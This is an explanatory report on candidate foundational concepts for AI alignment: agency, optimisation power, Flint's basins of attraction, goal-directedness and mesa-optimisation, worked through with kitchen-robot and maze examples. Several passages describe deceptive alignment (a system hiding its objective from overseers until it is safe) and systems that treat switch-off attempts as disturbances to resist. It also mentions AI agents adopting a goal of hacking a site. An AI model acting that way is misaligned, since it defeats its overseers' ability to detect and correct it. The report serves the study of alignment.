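# Agency, intelligence, optimisation, search and learning as foundational concepts for AI alignment

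## What a foundational concept has to do for alignment

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, rather than other goals that training happened to produce. The alignment problem is that nobody knows how to do this reliably for very capable systems. Developers mostly train a neural network by adjusting its weights until its outputs score well, rather than specifying its goal directly, and the network may score well for reasons they didn't intend. People usually notice and correct such mistakes in weak systems, but a system that plans better than its supervisors might hide the mistake or prevent them from correcting it.

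A theory of alignment has to say which systems it is about, and its foundational concept is the one it defines first in order to do this. Researchers have proposed optimisation, internal search, intelligence, learning, using world knowledge to pursue goals, and agency, and some argue that none of these should come first.

Some disagreements in the field arise because researchers are trying to align different things. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) notes that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what is being aligned and to what. It identifies three common pairs of answers. Some researchers want to align a model's measurable behaviour on a task with what its developers intend. A chatbot that invents facts fails by this standard. Others want to align a deployed system, together with its social setting, with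 some outside norm. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as designed can fail by that standard if it polarises its users. A third group wants to align the target that a highly capable future system optimises for, so that the system does not take control from people. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this third line of work, around 2016, and later spread to the others.

Jha and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict. Work that makes a model invent fewer facts helps with the first two, but it also makes the model more competent, which worries people in the third group unless the work includes specific countermeasures. Training a model until its written reasoning looks unobjectionable may please users but also leave the model better at hiding what it intends. They do not measure how often such conflicts arise, because they hold that the conceptual work has to come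 first, and they grant that some techniques, such as filtering training data, may serve several aims at once. The possibility of such conflicts is still enough to explain why two researchers can disagree about whether the same result is progress.

The third aim needs a foundational concept most. Jha and colleagues define a misaligned system, in this sense, as one that "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". A flood also has undesirable effects but doesn't optimise for them, so the definition depends on what a system would have to do, or be like inside, to count as optimising.

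### A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen

Most attempts at an answer use four terms. Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup from a kitchen it has never entered. The robot's environment is everything it acts on and receives observations from, including the cupboards, the cup and the person waiting. The cup is in one of three cupboards, so there are three possible environments. The robot's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to these environments before it observes anything, say 0.5 for the left cupboard, 0.3 for the middle and 0.2 for the right.

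A policy is a rule that gives the robot's next action for each history of observations and actions. "Open the cupboards from left to right until the cup turns up, then deliver it" is a policy. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that are preferred. Let a delivered cup be worth 10, minus 1 for every door the robot opens. The expected utility of a policy π is then

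EU(π) = Σₑ p(e) · U(π, e)

where p(e) is the prior probability of environment e, and U(π, e) is the utility of the outcome that π brings about there. Searching from left to right gives 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.3. Searching from right to left gives 7.7. If the robot opens the left cupboard and finds it empty, Bayes's rule raises the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

Under a third policy, the robot tears the whole row of cupboards off the wall in one movement and picks the cup out of the wreckage. It loses only the points for opening one door, so it scores 9 wherever the cup was. This beats both of the other policies because the utility function leaves out damage to the wall. Making the robot cleverer doesn't help, because the better it is at finding high-scoring policies, the more likely it is to find this one.

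Mistaken beliefs can also cause harm, even when the goal is harmless. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians to the field, gives the example of a drone whose goal is to deliver a pizza. It sets the pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the address.

A real robot need not contain a utility function or a prior. A trained network is a very large collection of numbers, and these terms may describe it well, badly or not at all.

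### What the choice decides

A safety team deciding whether to worry about the kitchen robot will look for different evidence depending on which concept its theory starts from. If the theory starts from internal search, the team will examine the network for a process that generates and compares plans. If they find none, the theory does not apply to the robot, even if the robot has already caused damage. A team whose theory starts from success across many environments would test the robot in a hundred kitchens without examining the network. The two teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same robot without either making an error.

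The first concept also determines which theorems one can state. The best-known example is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Levine uses to explain why economists model agents as maximising utility. Suppose a system has preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose also that these preferences can compare any two lotteries, contain no cycles, do not jump when probabilities change slightly, and stay the same when both lotteries are mixed with a third in the same proportion. Then there is a utility function such that the system prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function is unique up to scale and starting point, so doubling every utility and adding five would change no choice. This is a strong result about systems with such preferences, but it doesn't apply to a system that has no preferences over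 lotteries, or has them only when someone phrases the question a certain way.

### Four tests

The rest of this report applies the same four questions to each candidate concept. The questions are a working list that the field has not agreed on as a standard, though researchers do ask each of them in some form.

- Inclusion: does the concept cover the AI systems that cause the concern?
- Exclusion: does it leave out hazards of unrelated kinds?
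- Proof: does it support theorems or guarantees?
- Checking: can anyone find out whether a real system falls under it?

*Goal-Directedness*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish, argues for a formal definition on the grounds that the concept might help in deciding which kind of AI to try to align. Shimi (2021), in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, complains that he cannot tell whether a goal-directed system would produce a particular behaviour, which makes the risks hard to understand and detect. A definition can now be tested against real cases. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and by Levine's account another AI agent, not a human, supplied that goal. A definition that excluded those agents would need a strong justification.

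A foundational concept also has to exclude some harms. Jha and colleagues separate harms that come from a system's misdirected competence from harms that come from incompetence, such as those of a predictive policing model that learned shallow associations from biased records. Both kinds matter, but they need different remedies, and a concept that covered every harm software can cause would not help anyone choose the right remedy.

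*Comparison of terms related to agency*, a page on Issa Rice's personal wiki, shows both pressures. It lists overlapping terms ("agent", "optimizer", "consequentialist", "goal-directed" and others), questions to ask about any system, and about twenty cases to try them on. The questions include whether the system works by going through candidate answers one after another, whether it has a model of the world that it can consult, and whether an optimisation process produced it. The cases include humans, natural selection, a chess program, a rocket's targeting system, a thermostat, a plant and a bottlecap. The bottlecap is a useful case because it keeps water in a bottle very reliably, and someone designed it to do so, yet hardly anyone would call it an agent. Rice leaves the grid of answers blank, which fits how unsettled the vocabulary is.

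On proof and checking, Levine considers the common objection that only a software system's operator can have goals, not the software itself. He thinks the objection deserves a mathematical reply, with definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether a system has any. But researchers can measure some important properties without such definitions. One is an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, at which the system succeeds about half the time. Levine reports that on a suite of software tasks it rose from seconds to about sixteen hours by May 2026. Anyone with the tasks can check this measure, but it doesn't define a goal, so it can do well on the fourth test without addressing the third.

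### Behaviour and structure

Definitions of these concepts are either behavioural, based on which outputs follow which inputs, or structural, based on how a system works inside. Xu (2021), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, makes this distinction for goals. The behavioural approach is roughly to treat a system as having intentions and see whether that predicts what it does, while the mechanistic approach is to examine how the system represents and uses the goal.

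Two kitchen robots illustrate the difference between behavioural and structural definitions. The first stores a table with the right action for every possible history in a three-cupboard kitchen. The second stores a prior and a utility function and uses them to work out each action. Both do exactly the same thing in every three-cupboard kitchen, so a behavioural definition restricted to such kitchens has to classify them alike, while a structural definition can distinguish them by how they choose their actions.

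The argument for going by behaviour is that harm depends on what systems do. If two robots would act identically in every possible situation, someone who cares about the kitchen has no reason to fear one more than the other. But nobody observes every situation. If a fourth cupboard is added, the robot that uses a table has no entry for it, while the robot that plans can carry on. The worst case for a purely behavioural test is a system that hides its objective until it is safe from interference, a possibility researchers call "deceptive alignment", because it behaves well in exactly the situations its overseers see. So even if behaviour is what matters in the end, we may still need to look inside a system to predict it.

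Looking inside a system for its goal is also difficult, because a system can pursue a goal without storing one. The LessWrong page gives the example of simple reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards to map each situation directly to an action. Such an agent can repeatedly steer its environment toward the same few states without internally representing those states as a goal. By contrast, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

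Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either kind of definition can provide an objective measure. They start from a behavioural definition on which a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that this hypothesis predicts its movements well. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so aimless wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit. The same problem arises for a stone that "craves" cheese. The original definition addresses such cases with a clause that no system counts as goal-directed toward something it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond with the example of a mouse whose every move ends in a black hole, where it is unclear whether the clause applies until someone decides how to describe the mouse's options. Adding a second mouse makes each animal's best move depend on the other's, and the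 computation then grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Another problem, which affects structural methods equally, is deciding exactly what counts as an agent's goal. For example, a tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it within a certain number of minutes. Researchers need to settle such questions before a probe trained on a network's internal states can find "the" goal.

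Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. They may be right, but a measure of fit can still distinguish models that predict a mouse's next move in a maze from models that do not. Their examples show that anyone who claims to have checked a system for goals should specify which goals they checked for, how finely they described them, and what else was in the system's environment.

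### Purpose as feedback

An early attempt to define purpose for both machines and animals came out of the Second World War. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system compares its present state with a target and acts to reduce the difference.

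In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow turned this into a classification. They studied behaviour and set aside the "functional" method, their term for the study of internal organisation. They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed toward a final condition. Someone who lifts a glass of water selects the purpose, not the individual muscle contractions. A roulette wheel does not qualify as purposeful because it is random by design, and neither does a clock, which runs in an orderly way but toward no final state. A gun can serve a purpose, but reaching the target is not part of how the gun itself works. A torpedo that seeks its target does qualify, because the remaining error controls its course.

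The paper also ranks behaviour by how much prediction it requires. An amoeba only follows a source, a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target.

This definition does rather well on exclusion, and one can easily check by moving the target and seeing whether the torpedo turns. The paper contains no theorems, though, and Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition of purposeful behaviour is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", though they still find the concept useful. They tighten it by reserving the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then give a snake's strike as an example of purposeful behaviour without any, because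 the strike is too fast for the snake to correct.

The snake example bears on which systems the concept should include. A machine that makes a complete plan and then carries it out with its sensors switched off gets no correction from the goal while it acts. It ranks below a thermostat by the feedback criterion, even though it could be far more dangerous.

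## Optimisation as reaching a small target

A machine that plans once and then acts with its sensors off scores badly on feedback, but it can still bring about a result that would almost never happen by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a measure of that improbability. On his account, optimisation has happened when part of the world ends up in a state that ranks high in an agent's preferences and was unlikely to arise by itself.

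### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The calculation needs a list of possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst, and a baseline probability for each, meaning how likely it would be if nobody were optimising. One adds up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good as the one the agent reached. Optimisation power is minus the logarithm of that total, to base 2:

OP = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

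Suppose a robot has to make a room as bright as possible using a panel of ten two-way switches. The panel has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, each giving a different brightness. The robot chooses the fourth-brightest, so only 4 settings are at least as good, counting the one it chose. If all settings are equally likely to begin with, the probability of one at least this good is 1/256, and the robot has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. Choosing the brightest setting would have taken 10 bits, the most this panel allows, and choosing one halfway down the ranking would have taken 1.

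The score depends on both the ranking and the baseline, and the panel itself determines neither. If the owner wanted the room dark, 1,021 of the 1,024 settings would be at least as good as the robot's, and the same result would score about 0.004 bits. If springs in the switches pull the panel into one of the four brightest settings half the time when nobody touches it, the score drops from 8 bits to 1. A researcher who picks the ranking after seeing the result can put whichever setting the robot reached at the top and credit the robot with all 10 bits.

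The measure also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Going from the fourth-brightest setting to the brightest adds 2 bits whether the light gets slightly brighter or much brighter. A single result also isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck, because someone who flips the switches at random will score about 1.4 bits on average, and 8 or more about once in 256 tries.

Yudkowsky takes the ranking of outcomes from the agent's preferences, so we have to know which thing is the agent, and what it prefers, before we can measure optimisation. This is awkward for a theory meant to begin with optimisation.

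### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) tries to define optimisation without referring to an agent. He treats whatever does the work and whatever it works on as one physical system, and considers how that system changes over time. He calls each possible arrangement of the system a configuration. An optimising system tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a smaller set, the target configuration set, and keeps moving toward that target set if disturbed on the way. A building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint would be an example. If someone enters at night and takes down a wall, the crew puts it back up the next day.

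His most precise example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It looks for the lowest point of the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. The method is gradient descent: at each step the program works out the slope of the function at its current estimate and moves the estimate slightly downhill. The slope is 4x(x² − 2) and the step size is 0.001, so each step replaces x with

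x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

At the starting estimate of 1, the slope is 4 · 1 · (1 − 2) = −4 and the new estimate is 1.004. The slope at 1.004 is about −3.984, so the next estimate is 1.00798. The estimate climbs toward 1.41421, in smaller steps as the slope flattens. The program stops after about 1,300 steps, when the slope is close enough to zero.

Suppose someone pauses the program halfway and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916 and the one after it about 2.840. The program eventually returns to the same root, and its final answer differs from the undisturbed one by about a billionth. Most software doesn't recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable in a web server while it is handling a request, the server will probably crash or send back the wrong page.

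Some starting estimates don lead the program to √2, although Flint writes that any number will do. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately with the wrong answer. From −1 it settles on −√2. If someone overwrites the estimate with 30, the next two values are −77.76 and about 1,802, and they keep growing without limit. One can prove from the update rule that the basin for √2 includes every number between 0 and about 15.8. These exceptions fit Flint's general point that every basin has an edge. He says that an optimising system "dies" when something pushes it over the edge of its basin, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth crossing the edge of its basin.

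In the mathematics of dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by a fixed rule), an attractor is a set of states that a system settles into from many starting points. Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to this one. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment, goes further in a review of the essay, arguing that the clause about disturbances is redundant because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point. She seems to be right, and this helps the definition on the test of proof, since researchers can use an established branch of mathematics with it. Her larger objection is that the definition leaves out learning.

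### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is one of three properties Flint uses to compare optimising systems. It covers how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from, and how large they can be. A self-driving car crossing a city can recover if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone scrambles the code in its computer.

Duality is the extent to which a system can be separated into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A robot moving a vase is highly dual, and a tree is not dual at all. Flint notes that in highly dual systems the optimising part is often the fragile one. The robot copes with a nudge to the vase, but many tiny changes to its circuits would disable it. This is only a tendency of current machines. A well-built AI system should survive a corrupted disk or the loss of a server, and it would still be clear which part was optimising.

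A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimising system. Changing the 2 in the square-root program's slope formula to a 3 makes the estimates converge on √3, about 1.732, just as reliably. The vase robot is retargetable too, because its destination is stored in a few memory cells. No tiny change to a ball in a valley will make it roll somewhere else. A tree is in between, because it would need the same genetic change in all of its cells to grow leaves of another shape.

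This last property is the most directly relevant to alignment. An error in a retargetable system's goal does not make the system less competent. Flint describes a robot built to bring a ball to the lowest point of a valley. If a sign in its code is flipped, it carries the ball to the highest point instead, and gets around obstacles just as well. Retargetability also lets people correct a system if they can find the right place to make the change, which need not be where the goal is stored. For example, turning up a thermostat's dial makes a house warmer, and so does a sensor that reads five degrees too low.

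### Balls, trees, billiard tables and satellites

A ball in a valley counts as an optimising system because it ends up at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts, and a push along the way only changes its route. The system is not very robust, since the ball would stop rolling if someone carved it into a cube. Adding a clever robot makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise hold it back indefinitely. Flint infers that there is no sharp line between systems that optimise and systems that don't, and that a series of cases runs from the ball alone to the ball with the robot.

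Flint's longest example is a tree growing from a seed in a sealed block of fertile soil and air. The contents of the block tend toward one of the many configurations that include a full-grown tree. Cutting off a branch affects which of those configurations the tree reaches, but it still grows to full size, and it may do so even from a stump. Natural selection isn't the optimiser here, because it produced the seed but plays no part in the growth of this one plant. The DNA isn't a good candidate either, because it does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and damage to the copy in one cell hardly matters. Flint concludes that a tree optimises without containing an optimiser, and that it is not a goal-directed agent. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, and trees grow toward light and drop their leaves when the season turns, which looks a little like acting on information.

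A billiard table with the balls in motion does not meet the definition. Moving one of the balls while they are rolling changes where they come to rest, so there is no target they reach despite such disturbances. A satellite does not meet the definition either, because a small push has a small and predictable effect on its orbit, but the satellite never returns to the old one.

These verdicts depend on how one describes each system. Air drag gradually brings down a satellite in low orbit, so if the target is "wreckage on the ground", the satellite resembles the ball in the valley. If thrusters correct its course, its original orbit becomes a target and the drag becomes a disturbance. On a nearly frictionless table with pockets, most of the billiard balls would eventually drop into the pockets whatever anyone did to them along the way. Flint's essay is inconsistent about satellites, because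 near the end it gives one in orbit as an example of a system that loops stably through its target states. One therefore has to specify what belongs to a system, what its target is and what counts as a disturbance before one can say whether it is an optimising system. Physicists make similar choices whenever they build a model, but they don't usually use the result to judge which machines are dangerous.

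The definition is also very broad. Flint accepts that it covers a galaxy with a large black hole at its centre, where the target is an even larger black hole, and he grants that his concept is not yet a good account of agency. A safety team that used it as the foundational concept would still need a way to exclude such cases.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, raised a problem for definitions like Yudkowsky's. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and only a tiny fraction of the water's possible configurations have all of it inside. Suppose a one-litre bottle is in a 1,000-litre cupboard, and the baseline is that each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the cupboard. Each molecule that stays in the bottle then contributes about 10 bits, and a litre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Relative to a preference for the water to stay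 in the bottle, the cap has exerted more than 10²⁶ bits of optimisation, compared with the robot's 8.

Flint replies that the capped bottle has no basin larger than its target. The water starts inside and stays inside, and if someone takes a molecule out, nothing brings it back. With an ordinary cap, this result doesn't depend on Flint choosing a small basin, because water outside the bottle wouldn't return even if he included those configurations. A larger basin would matter for a special cap that let molecules in but never out, because water vapour in the cupboard would slowly collect in the bottle. That would be an optimising system, which seems right, so Flint's reply holds up if one always includes some configurations outside the target and checks whether the system moves from them into the target.

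This does have a drawback. Imagine a very capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set exactly as it is, and which would abandon that goal if anyone moved a piece. The pieces start and end in the same position, so a careless application of the definition would put the AI in the same class as the bottle cap. The AI's tendency to remove threats shows up as movement toward a target only if the configurations are described more fully, for example by including a person walking toward the board.

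Filan's other example is the human liver. A person trying to earn money would stop earning if their liver failed, so a definition that looks only at results might imply that the liver optimises for income. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that there need not be a fact about which part is "the optimiser". He compares asking which part it is to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Filan has since said that he does consider a liver an optimiser of the tasks it performs in the body, and that he finds only the claim about income absurd.

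Developers can't easily avoid asking which part of a system is responsible, because they have to decide whether to retrain the model, change the software around it, or restrict its users. One way to describe a part's role is to say that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment makes the whole an optimising system for that task's target. This gives a simple argument for worrying about AI. Companies want systems that reach their targets despite more and more kinds of disturbance, and an attempt to switch the system off is a disturbance too. But this definition still has the liver problem, since giving a working liver to someone who lacks one also turns them into a system that earns money. Similarly, accounting software turns a bookkeeper who wants the figures to balance into a system that balances them. Requiring the system to reach its target whatever the people in it do would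 rule out the accounting software and most other tools, but it is less clear that it would rule out the liver.

### Objections about steps, states and targets

Some optimisation programs find the answer in a single pass. To minimise (x − 3)², a program can set the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solve for x = 3. Textbooks would call this optimisation, but the program produces no series of improving estimates, and nothing corrects the error if a bit flips during the calculation. Flint concedes that his definition departs from ordinary usage by excluding such programs. He points out that practical solvers nearly always iterate, because errors tend to build up in one-pass methods, and says he is interested in processes that keep driving the world toward a target despite disturbances.

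Treating the computer's memory as the system would make the one-pass solver qualify, since the memory goes from arbitrary contents to the right answer, but a program that only writes "3" would then qualify too. As it stands, the definition also excludes the machine that plans once and then acts with its sensors switched off, although Yudkowsky's measure would fully count its optimisation.

Other objections concern how to count configurations. If a system is scored by how small its target set is compared with its basin, anyone can raise the score by adding dummy variables that the system resets to zero at every step. A hundred dummy variables with two values each make the basin 2¹⁰⁰ times larger and leave the target the same size, which adds 100 bits to the score. Flint requires descriptions of physical configurations, down to the atoms of the computer, which rules out variables that exist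 only on paper. This doesn't rule out a real program that repeatedly sets real memory to zero. If the memory is 64 bits long, that program scores 64 bits for an easy task. A rule to use the simplest adequate description might help, but two people could still disagree about which description is simplest, and nobody has shown that their scores would have to be close.

The same problem arises with heat. A metal bar that is hot at one end soon reaches an even temperature, and it does so from almost any starting pattern, even if someone cuts a piece off. If we record the temperature of each half as a whole number from 0 to 99 degrees, only 100 of the 10,000 combinations are even, so the target is fairly small. If we instead count arrangements of atoms, nearly all those with a given amount of energy look like an evenly warm bar, so the target is almost as large as the basin and there is hardly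 any optimisation. Flint counts in the second way when he considers the universe as a whole, which drifts toward maximum disorder, and he concludes that it is at best an extremely weak optimising system.

If one consistently counts exact arrangements of atoms, though, the definition has a problem with every closed system, because the laws of physics never turn a large set of such arrangements into a smaller one. This applies to a sealed chamber with a tree in it as much as to the bar. Flint raises a related worry, that any sealed system eventually runs down and decays into a uniform gas. He suggests assuming an outside source of power, or asking only what a system tends toward up to some time T. He adds, fairly, that nobody describes a thermostat with the caveat that the house will one day fall apart. With these amendments the definition can cover the tree, but it still covers the bar too,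 since the bar needs no power source and reaches its target quickly.

Both cases suggest that what counts as a target depends partly on the observer. "A full-grown tree" and "an even temperature" seem like natural categories to people, but a different observer might group the configurations differently. *Defining optimization*, a page by Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group on the mathematics of agents, describes the extreme version of this worry, in which one can claim that whatever a system does was exactly its target. The page doesn't treat this as a serious threat, but it says a good definition should clear the matter up. Flint's requirement about disturbances partly does this. If someone claims that the billiard balls' target was the exact positions where they stopped, one can repeat the shot, nudge a ball, and see that they stop elsewhere.

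Testing whether a system still reaches a target after being perturbed doesn't rule out targets that are robust but uninteresting. For example, training a neural network might reliably keep the average size of its weights within a certain range, and that range would be a target by Flint's definition. A safety team would have to judge for itself which targets matter.

The last difficulty is that some goals have no final state. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will always try to go faster, and a bank balance has no upper limit, as Flint notes in discussing the liver. A natural fix is to replace the target set with a utility function and require that utility tends to rise despite disturbances. Flint worries that every system's behaviour fits some utility function, so everything would count as optimising. He considers requiring the function to be simple, but isn't confident that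 this would work. The discussion moved him toward thinking that a version based on preferences is possible, provided it includes a measure of how tightly the system's path is constrained. A rock sitting in a box would score zero on such a measure, because the only utility function that fits it well values every state equally.

### Dovetail's definitions

Dovetail's *Optimization* adopts the version with an ordering, defining an optimising system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. This covers the traveller who always wants more speed, because the definition doesn't require a final target state. However, whether a system counts as optimising then depends on an ordering that someone has to supply. For example, a falling stone counts as optimising if lower positions rank as better, but not if the ordering is reversed.

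Dovetail builds further notions on this base, each of which needs an additional assumption. If there is a probability distribution over the states, one can measure progress in bits. A robot that starts with the light panel at the 512th-brightest setting, worth 1 bit, and ends at the fourth-brightest, worth 8, has gained 7 bits. Dovetail uses "optimization power" for the rate of progress, by analogy with power in physics, so if the robot took 14 seconds, its power was half a bit per second. Yudkowsky uses the same term for a total number of bits. If the states also have a spatial layout, one may be able to trace the optimisation to a particular region, which Dovetail calls an optimiser. Dovetail introduces robustness and retargetability only at this point, whereas Flint includes resistance to disturbance in the definition itself.

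*Defining optimization* accepts that simple attractors count as optimisers, which critics had given as a reason to reject the definition. The ball in the valley is an optimiser, and so presumably is the metal bar, but Dovetail considers agents more interesting. The page also grants that the states of many physical systems spread out again in the long run, so optimisation may be a temporary feature of a system's path. This position is consistent, but it leaves the concept of an agent to exclude systems like the ball. Dovetail says that agents seem especially dangerous because, unlike the ball, they are "trying" to bring about the changes, and defining optimisation as rising through an ordering does not explain what trying is.

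Work on the definition continues. Posts that cite Flint's essay include *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025) and *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (March 2026). According to Dovetail, the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and people mostly feel that they know one when they see it. The group treats defining optimisation and finding practical ways to tell whether a system optimises as separate problems, because an exact definition might be impossible to apply to a real machine. Nobody could list every configuration of a household robot and its kitchen, let alone of a large AI system and the internet. A tester can still hide the cup, block a cupboard or move the robot, and see whether the cup arrives anyway. These trials give evidence only about the disturbances tested, and a deceptively aligned robot could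 pass them.

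## Search inside the system

One reason to define the dangerous kind of system by its internal workings is that a system could be deceptively aligned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or similar options for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Hubinger called this a "very mechanistic" definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast.

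A bottle cap is not an optimiser under this definition, however many bits it scores on Yudkowsky's measure, because it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the searching. The ball in the valley and the cooling metal bar are not optimisers either, because they don't search. The machine that plans once and then acts with its sensors off clearly qualifies. The kitchen robot that works out each action also qualifies, but the one that looks up the same actions in a table does not.

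### Two objectives

Developers usually train a network by gradient descent, which searches for weights that score well. The training algorithm is therefore an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimiser. The trained network may not be an optimiser itself. For example, training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier probably doesn't search for anything. But a network could run its own planning algorithm, which predicts the results of various plans and picks the most promising. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser, a name coined as the opposite of "meta-optimiser".

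There are then two distinct objectives. The base objective is the criterion by which training chooses the network's weights, and the programmers write it. The mesa-objective is the criterion by which the network chooses its actions, and it is whatever training happened to find that led to good scores.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. Over 1,000 training mazes, an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things would both score 1,000, so the developers couldn't tell them apart by their training scores. If the developers then tested both agents on 100 mazes with blue doors and a red chair in a corner, the agent that looks for doors would score 100 and the other would score 0, even though it would reach the chair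 by a sensible route every time.

Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent pseudo-aligned, and the possibility of such agents is the main reason for their definition. An agent that had only memorised turns would probably get lost in the new mazes, but an agent that searches can work out good actions for a maze it has never seen, so it stays competent even when its objective is wrong. They call the task of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" is the task of making the base objective match what the programmers want. The kitchen robot that tore the cupboards off the wall was an outer alignment failure, because it did exactly what its utility function rewarded.

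The definition also avoids a problem that worried Flint, which is that some utility function fits the behaviour of any system. Hubinger and colleagues accept that even a brick has a "behavioural objective", one that an ideal observer could infer from what it does. A bottle cap's behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap, which is uninteresting because nothing inside the cap uses that objective to choose between options.

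### Why training might produce a search

Whether mesa-optimisers are likely is a separate question, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model of it. Suppose a robot will face N kitchens, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimisation power to spend. Building a search that contributes x bits in whatever kitchen the robot is in costs f(x) bits. The rest goes into fixed reactions, and training has to divide it among all the kitchens. The optimisation power available in each kitchen is then

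(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. The function f is left open, so take P = 1,000 and f(x) = 2x² as an illustration. With 4 kitchens the best x is 1, and the search supplies only 1 of the 250.5 bits available in each kitchen. With 80 kitchens the best x is 20, and the search supplies 20 of 22.5 bits. Without any search, the robot would have just 12.5 bits in each of the 80 kitchens.

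The result depends heavily on assuming that no two kitchens have anything in common. Real kitchens do, so a reaction that training tunes in one will often help in another, and the advantage of search is smaller than the formula implies. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model. They also argue that a training process that favours compact solutions might produce a general method for solving mazes even if it only uses one long maze, because the general method may take less information to store than a list of every turn through that maze.

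Other features of training make search less likely. A penalty on running time favours reactions worked out in advance. Gradient descent also improves a network by small steps, and a half-built search algorithm may be useless, so training might never reach a complete one. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that training can reach a complete search algorithm in one artificial setting, where a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has to find a path through a graph. The paper constructs a transformer with k layers that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 5 steps for five layers and 33 for eight. It proves that gradient training can find this transformer if the training examples are suitably chosen and have the intermediate steps written out.

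### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to the definition, because he thought it covered only selection, one of two things people mean by optimisation. The other is control. A selection process tries options one after another, finds out how good each is, and eventually outputs one of them. Training a network works like this, and only the final weights matter. A control process gets a single run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try ten routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes affects which turns it can make later.

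The difference matters for measuring optimisation. Suppose the robot with the ten light switches can try settings freely before leaving one on. All 1,024 settings are real options, and an observer can compare the robot's final choice with a random one. If each switch jams after one flip, the robot is controlling. It reaches one setting, and the observer has to decide what else it could have reached and what would have happened without it. Demski therefore regards a controller's optimisation power as much more subjective. The observer may also have to guess the controller's utility function, because the controller may not represent one.

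Demski admits that he can't state the distinction between selection and control exactly. He considers whether selection might simply be optimisation where only the final result counts, and control optimisation where every step counts. This fits his view that a gambler choosing between slot machines is a controller, because the gambler can return to any machine at any time but pays for each pull. But it would make natural selection a form of control, since the organisms in every generation actually live or die, and he is sure that natural selection is selection. He ends up suspecting that selection and control may be two ways to analyse a system, and that some systems need both.

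### From thermostat to chess program

Demski considers a series of cases to ask at what point a powerful controller becomes an agent. The least agent-like case is a bottle cap, which has no sensors and no way of acting. A thermostat can sense the temperature and correct it when it drifts. Ordinary thermostats store a target temperature, but a more complicated device could use many sensors to drive many corrections, with no single part storing the target.

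He thinks of plants as very complex thermostats of this sort. They have no apparent stored target, yet they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, and he is willing to call them relatively agentic. Hubinger and colleagues also mention plants, but as organisms that only carry out heuristics, rules of response that evolution selected in advance.

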